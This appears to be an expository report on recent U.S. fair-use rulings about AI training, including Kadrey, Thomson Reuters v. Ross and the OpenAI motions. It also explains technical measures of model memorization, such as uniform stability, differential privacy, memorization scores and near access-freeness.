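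The plaintiffs lost because they barely argued dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. Meta's expert found no effect of Llama on sales of their books. Chhabria emphasised that he was ruling on thirteen authors' claims and that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He thought developers would often need permission to train on protected works.

Alsup and Chhabria disagree about which losses the fourth factor covers. Alsup's view fits the principle that copyright leaves others free to compete with works of their own, so a novelist has no claim against a rival who learned the craft by reading her books. Chhabria relied on the statute's wording, which refers to the effect of "the use" on the market. Meta's use was the copying for training, so on his reading a loss from that copying counts even if each output is lawful. He called the comparison with schoolchildren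 inapt because a teacher cannot produce anything like the volume of competing text that a model can. The U.S. Copyright Office had supported a dilution theory in its report on training the month before.

Chhabria said that proving dilution also requires comparing the threat to the plaintiffs' market when developers can copy such books with the threat when they cannot. This resembles the comparison with a reference model, but it leaves a much larger body of work out of the training data. Leaving out all copyrighted romances may greatly change a model's ability to write romances, even though leaving out one novel may hardly change it. The plaintiffs had produced no evidence on how much the books improved Llama's ability to write competing works.

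### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* began years before the suits over chatbots. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short summaries called headnotes to judicial opinions. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a rival service that answered plain-language questions with relevant passages from opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The memo writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the passages graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

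Ross therefore used both the wording of the headnotes and the editors' judgement about which passage answered which question. Its finished system selected passages from about ten million opinions, none of them under copyright, and wrote no text of its own.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided the case at trial level, had left fair use largely to a jury in 2023, but he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). To identify copying, he compared the memo questions with 2,830 headnotes and with the underlying opinions. For 2,243 of the headnotes, he found the question so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. The comparison with the opinions excluded resemblances that came only from the judges' public words. When Bibas then applied the ordinary-observer test, he said that as a lawyer and judge he was himself an ordinary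 user of headnotes, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first U.S. appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had asked the court to consider a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to the appeal questions reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, accepted that using headnotes to train a program was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to lawyers, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But training was only an intermediate step in building a service that helped researchers find law, which was also what Westlaw used the headnotes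 for. She concluded the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

Ross compared itself to Google Books and to companies that had copied software to make compatible products. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the opinion, explains why the court rejected both comparisons. Google's search tool could lead a reader to buy a book, but Ross wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw. The software companies had needed to copy code to reach the unprotected parts they were entitled to use. Ross could have written its questions from the judicial opinions but used headnotes because that was easier, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

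The two courts gave different weight to the absence of copied text in Ross's output. Bibas gave Ross the third factor, the amount taken, because no headnote reached a user. The Third Circuit gave that factor to Thomson Reuters. Ross argued that it had taken only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed to take it. The absence of copied text did not win Ross any factor on appeal. Both courts gave Ross the second factor, but they did so because headnotes are largely factual.

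Market harm counted heavily at both levels. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for legal training data, a kind of loss that Alsup and Chhabria later declined to consider. Thomson Reuters had a more concrete case for this harm than the novelists did, because it had used its own headnotes to train an AI search function for Westlaw.

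Five months earlier, on 7 April 2026, the same appeals court held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website had probably made fair use of technical standards it republished word for word, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Governments had written those standards into their building codes. The site's purpose was to tell people what the law is, and the standards body had not proved that the site was taking its market. The use was transformative even though UpCodes gave its users the entire copied text. Ross gave its users none of the text it had copied, yet its use was barely transformative.

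### How far Ross reaches

The Third Circuit stressed that its decision did not concern generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Thomson Reuters had urged the court to keep the ruling narrow. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* quotes the company's brief as conceding that "there may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use".

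The lack of generated text does not explain why Ross lost. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag criticises Bibas for distinguishing generative AI without explaining why the difference matters. Sag notes that courts had approved other systems that analyse works without republishing them, such as plagiarism detectors. Judged only by outputs, Ross is closer to those systems than Claude or Llama is, because Ross could return only public court opinions.

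Purpose and competition separate the cases more convincingly. Ross used Westlaw's headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw did, in a product meant to replace Westlaw. Claude and Llama perform many tasks that no novel performs, and neither group of authors proved that they were losing readers to the models. Ross could also have used the judicial opinions themselves for free. A language model's developer has a stronger argument that it needs a wide range of expressive writing, although a judge might still ask why it could not license that writing or use books whose copyright has expired.

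These differences give a general-purpose chatbot better prospects than Ross had, but they do not protect every generative product. If a developer trained a model on one publisher's travel guides and sold it as a replacement for them, the purpose would look much more like Ross's. Under *Warhol*, a model might have to pass the transformation test separately for each service built on it. The same model could be transformative as a writing assistant and much less so as a news service that competes with the newspapers it was trained on.

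Interest groups read the decision according to their positions on copyright. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the ruling threatens generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are trial-court decisions, so they don't bind other judges.

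### The pending motions against OpenAI

Judge Stein in New York may give the next major ruling. After he allowed the claims over ChatGPT's outputs to proceed, the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that he accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations and individuals on 6 November. He had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November, and there is no sign of a decision by early December. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works.

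OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft say that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers reply that unlicensed copying has produced competing products. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court on 23 October that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. If the figure is accurate, that is about one verbatim output per 830,000 chats, but the publishers may contest both the expert's method and the definition of a verbatim output. The count also omits paraphrases and summaries, such as the summary of *A Game of Thrones* that Stein relied on in his earlier ruling.

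The low figure would help OpenAI most against a claim that ChatGPT replaces articles by repeating them. It would not rebut a claim that readers no longer visit a newspaper's site because ChatGPT gives them the news in new words. Part of that loss would come from ChatGPT supplying facts, which the newspaper does not own, so the publishers would also have to show harm recognised in copyright law. They could argue dilution, but Rijo reports opposition to that theory in several of the outside briefs.

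The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief supporting the publishers that training has no transformative purpose, that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older decisions OpenAI cites, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Stein must follow *Warhol* and, to the extent that *Warhol* leaves it intact, the Second Circuit's Google Books decision, but he does not have to follow the two California rulings or the Third Circuit. The publishers can stress the competition between the two products, and OpenAI can stress how little copied text the public receives.

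The table sorts the considerations in these cases by what a court would have to examine. A limit on a model's dependence on one book describes the model, so if it can serve as evidence, it is directly relevant to only a few rows. The last two rows belong to the fourth factor, but they affect how much weight a finding of transformation carries.

| Input | Property of | Role in the cases |
|---|---|---|
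| Purpose of the copying, compared with the original's purpose | Use | Central in *Warhol* and all three AI rulings |
| Range of tasks the system can perform | Model | Supported a new purpose in *Kadrey* |
| New expression or meaning in the result | Model, through its outputs | Central in *Campbell*; insufficient alone in *Warhol* |
| Copied text that reaches users | Model and use, since a developer can add filters | Helped Google, Anthropic and Meta; did not save Ross |
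| Need to copy this particular work | Use | Helped the parodists in *Campbell*; counted against Ross |
| Commercial character | Use | Weighs more when the purposes are similar |
| Substitution for the original | Market | Counted against Ross; not proved in *Bartz* or *Kadrey* |
| Lost fees for training licences | Market | Counted by Bibas; rejected by Alsup and Chhabria |
| Dilution by new, non-copying works | Market | Rejected by Alsup; accepted in principle by Chhabria |

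## Generalization, memorization and dependence on one training item

A model that does as well on new text as on its training text has learned patterns that carry over, but it may still have copied a particular work. Performance on new data is an average, and reproducing a single novel barely changes it. Uniform stability and differential privacy are stricter because they limit the effect of each training item separately.

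### The generalization gap and uniform stability

Researchers score a model with a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does on an item. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1. The training loss is the average loss over the *n* items in the training set, and the expected loss is the average over new items from the same source. The generalization gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. A model with an average loss of 0.20 on its training items and 0.30 on new ones has a gap of 0.10.

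Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure, not of one finished model. Take two training sets, *S* and *S′*, that are identical except that one item in *S* has a different item in its place in *S′*. As defined by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, a procedure is uniformly stable with constant γ if, for every such pair and every item *z*,

*expected loss on z after training on S − expected loss on z after training on S′ ≤ γ*

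The expectation is over the procedure's random choices, such as the order in which it reads the data. The item *z* can be any item, including the one that changed.

A short argument shows that the expected gap is at most γ:

1. Draw a training set *S* of *n* items, and then *n* fresh items from the same source.
2. Make a second training set by replacing the first item of *S* with the first fresh item. Train one model on each set.
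3. Measure both models on that fresh item. The first model has never seen it, so its loss there is, on average, the expected loss. The second model trained on it, so its loss there is, on average, the training loss.
4. The two training sets differ in one item, so the two losses differ by at most γ. The same holds for each of the other positions, and averaging over all *n* gives the result.

This limits the gap on average over the training sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, proved that the gap is also small for almost every training set. Their limit is γ times logarithmic factors, plus an ordinary sampling error of about 1/√*n*.

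Some common training methods are stable because they rarely use any one item. At each step, stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss on one randomly chosen item. The chance of choosing the swapped item is only 1/*n* per step, so in a short run the two models have little chance to diverge. For convex losses, which have a single valley, Hardt and colleagues proved that γ is at most 2*L*²/*n* times the sum of the step sizes, where *L* is an upper bound on the slope of the loss. With *L* = 1 and one pass through a million items at a step size of 0.01, γ is at most 0.02. Neural network losses are not convex, and the corresponding theorem for them applies only if the steps shrink as training goes on.

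### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the change in the whole result of training, not only in the loss. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give the standard definition. A randomized training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all training sets *S* and *S′* that differ in one item and every set *O* of possible results,

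*P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) is in O) + δ*

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can become more than 1.105 times as likely because of one item. A small positive δ allows for rare exceptions. Some definitions compare training sets with and without an item instead of swapping one. Because a swap is a removal followed by an addition, such a guarantee also covers swaps, but with twice the ε and a somewhat larger δ.

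Differential privacy implies uniform stability. Let *E* be the set of models that are more likely after training on *S* than after training on *S′*. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the two expected losses differ by at most the difference between the two probabilities of *E*. By the definition of differential privacy, that difference is at most (*e*^ε − 1) times the probability of *E* under *S′*, plus δ. Since that probability is at most 1, the procedure is uniformly stable with γ = *e*^ε − 1 + δ.

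*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves a tighter limit of 1 − *e*^−ε when δ is zero. The table compares the two limits.

| ε | Largest factor, *e*^ε | Usual limit on γ, *e*^ε − 1 | Tighter limit, 1 − *e*^−ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 148 | 147 | 0.993 |

At ε = 0.1 the expected gap is at most about a tenth. At ε = 5 the usual limit is 147, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1. The tighter limit stays below 1 but still allows almost any gap. Boudou and colleagues point out that the usual limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.69, and that such a small ε is generally hard to achieve. A private model with ε = 5 may still generalize well, but this theorem does not prove it.

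Although ε = 5 is too large to give a useful limit on the generalization gap, it can still rule out frequent recitation of a text that the model would almost never produce without training on it. Suppose a model trained without a certain poem would produce it once in a billion tries. If the poem is a single training item and δ is zero, training on it can raise that rate by a factor of at most 148, to about once in seven million.

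Stability, however, does not imply differential privacy. For example, a procedure might take a million numbers between 0 and 1 and predict that the next one will equal their exact average. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the actual number. Swapping one number moves the average by at most a millionth, so γ is at most a millionth. But the procedure adds no noise, so if *O* contains only the average of *S*, its probability is 1 after training on *S* and 0 after training on a set with a different average. The definition would then require 1 ≤ *e*^ε × 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is 1, a value that gives no protection. Anyone who knew the average and 999,999 of the numbers could calculate the remaining one exactly.

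Changing one training item can barely affect the loss even when the change is fully visible in the complete training result. For this reason, *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) describes differential privacy as qualitatively stricter than a requirement that limits only the change in loss.

### A model that recites one work in a million

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million works. The model's loss is 0.30 on new works and on 999,999 of the training works. The remaining work is a novel that the model reproduces perfectly, with a loss of 0. The training loss is then 0.2999997, and the generalization gap is 0.0000003.

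A test on new works would not detect such a gap. If losses typically vary by 0.1 from one work to another, a test on 10,000 new works estimates the expected loss with an error of about 0.001, more than three thousand times the gap. Even if the model recited a thousand of the training works, the gap would be only 0.0003, although the novelist could show a court her entire book in the model's output.

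Uniform stability with a small γ would rule out this model, because it limits the change in loss on every item. If the developer swapped the novel for another work, the loss on the novel would rise from 0 to 0.30, so γ must be at least 0.30.

A small γ may still allow some copying, depending on the loss. If the loss is 0 when the model recites the novel and 1 when it does not, then with γ = 0.01, training on the novel could raise the chance of recitation from almost nothing to one in a hundred. That would be a lot of copying for a service with millions of users. Differential privacy puts a much tighter limit on events that would otherwise be extremely rare, because it mainly limits how much training on one item can multiply a probability, whereas stability limits how much it can add.

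An average over the training set would also hide large differences between works, such as the one Lemley and Cooper found between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*.

### Feldman's memorization score

To measure the effect of one item, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares training with and without it. His definition is for classifiers, which assign a label to each input. For a training set *S* containing a picture and its label,

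*score = P(correct label after training on S) − P(correct label after training on S without this picture)*

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a rare bird correctly 95 per cent of the time if the photograph was in its training set and 15 per cent of the time otherwise. The score is 0.80. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. The model trained without the photograph serves as a reference model, but the score subtracts the two probabilities instead of dividing them.

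In expectation, the average score over the training set equals the generalization gap, apart from a negligible correction because one of the training sets has one fewer item. A large gap therefore means the classifier has memorized many labels, but a few items can have a score of 1 even when the gap is tiny, as with the recited novel. Differential privacy caps each score at *e*^ε − 1 + δ, and a uniform-stability condition on the predicted labels caps it at γ.

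The score can miss memorization when the training set contains near-duplicates. If it holds two almost identical photographs, removing one has little effect because the other remains, so both get low scores even if the model has memorized them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this criticism and concludes that the score actually measures whether the model can generalize from the other items. This matters for copyright because a popular novel may appear in the data many times, in pirated copies, long quotations and fan summaries. To measure how much a model depends on the novel, a researcher would have to remove all of this material.

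### Why accurate models may have to memorize

Feldman also offers an explanation of why the most accurate classifiers fit their training labels almost perfectly, including those of odd and mislabelled examples. Large collections of pictures have a long tail of many kinds of item, each of them rare. Suppose a training set of *n* pictures contains one picture of a certain kind of bird. That kind may be so rare that it never appears again, in which case memorizing its label is useless. Or it may make up about one picture in *n*, in which case memorizing the label will help with later pictures of that kind. A single example is not enough to tell which is true, so a classifier that does not memorize such examples loses the benefit of the useful ones.

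Feldman turns this into a theorem. The expected error of any learning procedure is at least

*lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong*

where a one-off example is the only one of its kind in the training set, and τ is the average frequency of such a kind in the source. He works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then one-offs, and each one the classifier gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten possible labels, a classifier that merely guesses on the one-offs gets nine in ten of them wrong. Its error is about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable figure, which is about 15 per cent.

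The argument requires a long tail with many kinds of example near a frequency of 1/*n*, because if the rare kinds are all much rarer than that, ignoring them adds almost no error. It also requires labels that the procedure cannot work out from the other examples. There is some experimental support. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that the memorized examples in standard image collections included mislabelled or bizarre pictures as well as correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing all the memorized examples made the classifiers significantly less accurate.

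The theorem has a serious limitation for copyright because it concerns labels. A classifier that has memorized the label "kestrel" for a photograph has retained a fact about the picture, but it may contain no recoverable trace of the photographer's choices of light and framing. Feldman mentions later work proving that, for some kinds of data, an accurate model must retain information about entire items. Haviv and colleagues point out that this result is conditional, because recovering the information requires prior knowledge of how the data are distributed. Neither result identifies protected expression, so neither establishes that copying a novelist's expression is unavoidable or that it happened.

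### Measuring memorization in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure unintended memorization, which is the information a model holds about particular training items beyond what general patterns account for. They estimate it as the number of bits by which an item is more likely under the trained model than under a reference model, counting negative results as zero. The answer to a sum such as 2 + 2 would count for almost nothing, because both models can predict it.

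To find out how much a model can memorize, they first removed the possibility of generalizing. They trained small language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information, and knowing one does not help predict another. As the training sets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

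The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which memorization grew by only about 0.78 bits per extra parameter. Both numbers measure the capacity that training achieved. Better training might store more, so neither number is a guaranteed upper limit on memorization.

Morris and colleagues then used real web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens, after carefully removing duplicates. Models trained on small sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on text the models had never seen, so correct completions were no longer evidence of memorization.

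Even so, a model can depend on an item without reproducing it. In some of the experiments, a simple test based on the loss distinguished training sequences from new ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers could extract none of the training sequences.

There are two reasons not to apply the extraction result directly to famous books. First, the training data was designed to contain no duplicates, whereas real training data may include many copies of a bestseller. Second, the reference models for web text had trained on a larger collection that included the smaller models' training data. If a reference model has itself memorized a passage, the trained model's memorization looks smaller than it is. A reference model with no access to the work would avoid this problem.

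A model's low average capacity per token does not rule out memorization of a particular book. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues report that one such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model can have memorized only a tiny fraction of its training data. But if storing a novel takes a million bits beyond a general knowledge of English, the same capacity could hold more than 28,000 novels. This is a rough estimate, because the figure of 3.6 bits comes from models hundreds of times smaller.

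### When image generators begin to copy

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and produce new ones by starting from pure noise. If such a model minimized its training loss perfectly, it would generate only copies of its training images. Recent experiments explain why this usually doesn't happen.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted a picture as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A model with 4 million parameters reached its best picture quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps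 for each photograph in the training set, or roughly 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs and 3 million with 10,000. A developer who stops between the two points gets good pictures with almost no measured copying. This interval widens as the training set grows, and would disappear with only about 330 photographs.

Larger training sets delay copying even when the model sees each photograph just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used every photograph at every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same proportional growth and finds that the number of images per step makes no difference.

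Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, extended the experiments to small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, using training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images and models of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger training sets again delayed copying, while larger models started copying sooner. They also measured how far the generated pictures, as a group, were from the training images and from test images the model had never seen. The two distances stayed nearly identical even as the model went from making new pictures to making copies. The training and test images come from the same source and resemble each other as groups, so a set of copied training images is also close to the test images.

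The change did show up in the gap between training and test loss. But developers tend to judge image generators by the group distances, because the loss is a poor guide to how good the pictures look. A developer relying on those distances could see no warning even when much of the output was copied, which is a far more extreme case than one recited novel in a million.

The timing results also describe only typical images. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion reproduced some of its training images, although its training set was far larger than any in these experiments. Stopping training early can make copying rare across a collection without limiting how much the model takes from a particular photograph.

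## Near access-freeness: bounding outputs against a model that never saw the work

Near access-freeness (NAF), which Vyas and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a separate limit for each work and applies it only to the model's outputs. The model may train on a novel and even hold a copy of it in its weights, provided it almost never outputs that copy. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) describes NAF as a one-sided relaxation of differential privacy. Training on a work may make an output much less likely, but not much more likely.

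### The definition

Let *C* be a copyrighted work in the training data, and let safe_*C* be a reference model that had no access to it. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x* and every such work *C*,

*divergence of p(·|x) from safe_C(·|x) ≤ k*

The stricter version uses maximum divergence, the largest log ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output. The condition then says that for every output *y*,

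*p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x)*

Adding up this inequality over any set *E* of outputs, such as all those substantially similar to *C*, proves the event bound:

*p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E|x)*

The looser version uses KL divergence, the average log ratio over the outputs that *p* produces. Because an average can hide one enormous ratio, Vyas and colleagues need an extra assumption to get a similar bound. If the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ, then

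*p(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × safe_C(E|x) + δ*

If δ, the last term, is one in a thousand, the bound allows the model to copy once in a thousand outputs, however small *k* is.

Applying near access-freeness still requires deciding what counts as a single work. Vyas and colleagues treat one painting, rather than an artist's whole output, as the unit because copyright does not protect a style. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the choice is harder for a series like *Harry Potter*, where the unit could be a chapter, a volume or all the books.

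The developer must also choose the reference model. The most direct option is to retrain without the work or anything derived from it, but this requires a new model for every work. A developer could instead use a model whose training data all predates the work, or one trained on a small collection of licensed and public-domain material. Chen and colleagues object that this freedom makes *k* unreliable as evidence, since a defendant with more money could build a better reference model and report a smaller *k*. Courts would still have to decide whether to accept any such comparison.

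### Reading k against the reference model's own chance

The same *k* can be strict for one work and meaningless for another. Suppose the reference model would produce a certain passage with probability 2^−300, which is a surprisal of 300 bits. With *k* = 100, a model that meets the bound produces the passage with probability at most 2^−200, which is negligible. With *k* = 300, the limit is 1, so the model could output the passage every time.

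*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves that this threshold is the same for maximum divergence, KL divergence and the family of measures between them. A limit of *K* bits gives no guarantee against copying a work whose surprisal is *K* bits or less. When the limit is below the threshold, the measures differ greatly. Under maximum divergence, each bit between the limit and the surprisal halves the permitted chance of copying. Under KL divergence, a model could recite the 300-bit passage half the time and imitate the reference model otherwise, with an average divergence of only about 150 bits.

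Surprisal usually grows with length because the reference model can diverge from the text at each further token. Barak, in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, calls reproducing a long work without access a "monkeys on a typewriter" event. Surprisal is much lower for a short phrase or for any text that the prompt supplies. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, the reference model will print it too. The definition permits this output, which Vyas and colleagues consider reasonable because pasting a poem into a word processor does not make the word processor an infringer.

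### Splitting the data and combining two models

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build a near access-free model out of ordinary ones. Their first method, CP-Δ, assumes that each copyrighted work appears in only one training item:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half. Call them *q*₁ and *q*₂. For any given work, at least one of them never saw it and can serve as the reference model.
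3. Give each output a probability proportional to the smaller of *q*₁(*y*|*x*) and *q*₂(*y*|*x*). For a limit on KL divergence, use their geometric mean, √(*q*₁*q*₂), instead.

The combined model favours outputs that are likely under both models. If only one of them memorized a passage, the other gives it a low probability, so the combined model does too.

The size of *k* depends on how much the two models overlap. For each output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and let *Z* be the sum of these over all outputs. *Z* is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. The combined model divides each smaller probability by *Z* so that its probabilities add up to 1. No output can therefore be more than 1/*Z* times as likely as it is under either model, so *k* is at most log₂(1/*Z*). For example, if *Z* is 1/8, *k* is at most 3 bits.

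In an extreme example, two models have each memorized a different work and recite it half the time. The rest of the time, both draw from the same range of other outputs, which includes neither work.

| Output | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Smaller of the two | Geometric mean | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the first half | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work in the second half | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
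| All other outputs together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Both ways of combining the models give the same model, which never produces either work. It makes every other output exactly twice as likely as under *q*₁ or *q*₂, so its true divergence from each is 1 bit, whether measured by maximum divergence or KL divergence. The theorem's bound for maximum divergence is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, which is exact. Its bound for KL divergence is 2 × log₂(1/½) = 2 bits, twice the true value, because the proof bounds the larger of the divergences from the two models by their sum.

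The combined model need not be much worse than the two models it combines. Vyas and colleagues prove that, when CP-Δ uses the smaller probability, the combined model is no further from either model than the two are from each other. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ by 1 per cent, entirely because each reproduces works from its own half of the data, the combined model loses that 1 per cent and keeps nearly everything else. However, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are each trained on only half the data, and a model trained on all of it might be better.

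If the two models share no possible output for some prompt, *Z* is zero and the method produces nothing. No other method could do better, because no model can stay within a finite number of bits of both.

### Rejecting outputs that look copied

Calculating *Z* for long texts would mean adding up probabilities over an enormous number of possible outputs. Vyas and colleagues' second method, CP-*k*, avoids this sum. It starts with any model *p*, such as one trained on all the data, draws an output from it, and checks how many bits more likely that output is under *p* than under *q*₁ and under *q*₂. If either figure exceeds a chosen threshold, the method discards the output and draws again.

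If the program accepts a fraction ν of the draws, the resulting model is near access-free with

*k = threshold + log₂(1/ν)*

The second term arises because discarding some outputs makes the remaining ones more likely. With a threshold of 20 bits and half the draws accepted, *k* is 21 bits and each answer takes two draws on average.

A lower threshold therefore does not always give a lower *k*, because it also makes the program reject more draws. Chen and colleagues saw this when they applied CP-*k* to a small model that predicts the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. With the threshold at 1, *k* was still above 1 for most prompts. If the models' output distributions for a prompt differ greatly, no threshold will make *k* small.

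### Works that appear more than once

Popular works usually appear in more than one training item. If three websites quote the same poem, a random split may well put a copy in each half, and then neither model can serve as a reference.

Vyas and colleagues solve this by dividing the data into more parts. If at most *m* items contain material from any one work, the developer uses *m* + 1 parts. The *m* items cannot be in every part, so at least one model is trained without the work. If three items quote a poem, the developer needs four parts, and the combined model uses the smallest of four probabilities.

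The drawbacks grow quickly with the number of parts. Each of the four models learns from only a quarter of the data, and adding models to the combination can only reduce the overlap, which raises *k*. If ten thousand pages quote a novel, the method would need 10,001 parts. Grouping related items by content or author before the split reduces the number of parts needed. But the guarantee then depends on finding every long quotation and close imitation, and Chen and colleagues consider it impossible to isolate them all in data collected from the internet.

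### The 2023 experiments

Vyas and colleagues presented their experiments as a proof of concept. For the image test, they added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. The copies made up about 2 per cent of the resulting data. They then split the data into two halves, each containing all the copies of one picture. A diffusion model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, and the model trained on each half reproduced the one it had seen.

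They then applied CP-*k* with a threshold of 500 bits. The log ratios of the generated pictures fell into two well-separated groups, and every picture in the higher group was a copy of a planted picture. The program accepted 96.5 per cent of the draws, and none of 2,000 pictures from the protected model was a copy. If those pictures were independent samples, the protected model's rate of copying was below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

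The guarantee is harder to interpret. Here *k* is just over 500 bits, which Vyas and colleagues round up to 501, so the protected model could be up to 2^501 times as likely as the reference model to produce a planted picture. They compare *k* with the picture's surprisal, the number of bits needed to encode it under the reference model. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the best models need about 2.5 bits for each, or 7,680 bits per picture. The chance that the protected model produces an exact copy is then at most about 2^501 × 2^−7680, or 2^−7179. This assumes that the reference model describes real photographs well and that the planted picture is typical.

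A court would not require an exact copy. Suppose each colour value could move up or down by as many as three steps out of 256, a change that few people would notice. That allows 7^3072 pictures, or about 2^8624. If the reference model gave each of them about the same probability as the original, the total would exceed 1, so this calculation gives no limit on near-copies. The true total is probably much lower, because most of those pictures are slightly speckled and real photographs are not. But without an estimate of that total, we cannot tell whether a *k* of 501 bits rules out a copy that differs from the original only in faint noise.

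For text, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models at two sizes, 125 million and 350 million parameters, with the two models in each pair trained on separate parts of a large collection of web pages. They applied CP-Δ to one token at a time. In the version that uses the smaller of the two models' probabilities, *k* averaged 13 per cent of the entropy of the next token for the smaller models and 7 per cent for the larger ones. Entropy is the average surprisal of a token, so on average *k* took away only a small part of the available protection. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than the models they came from.

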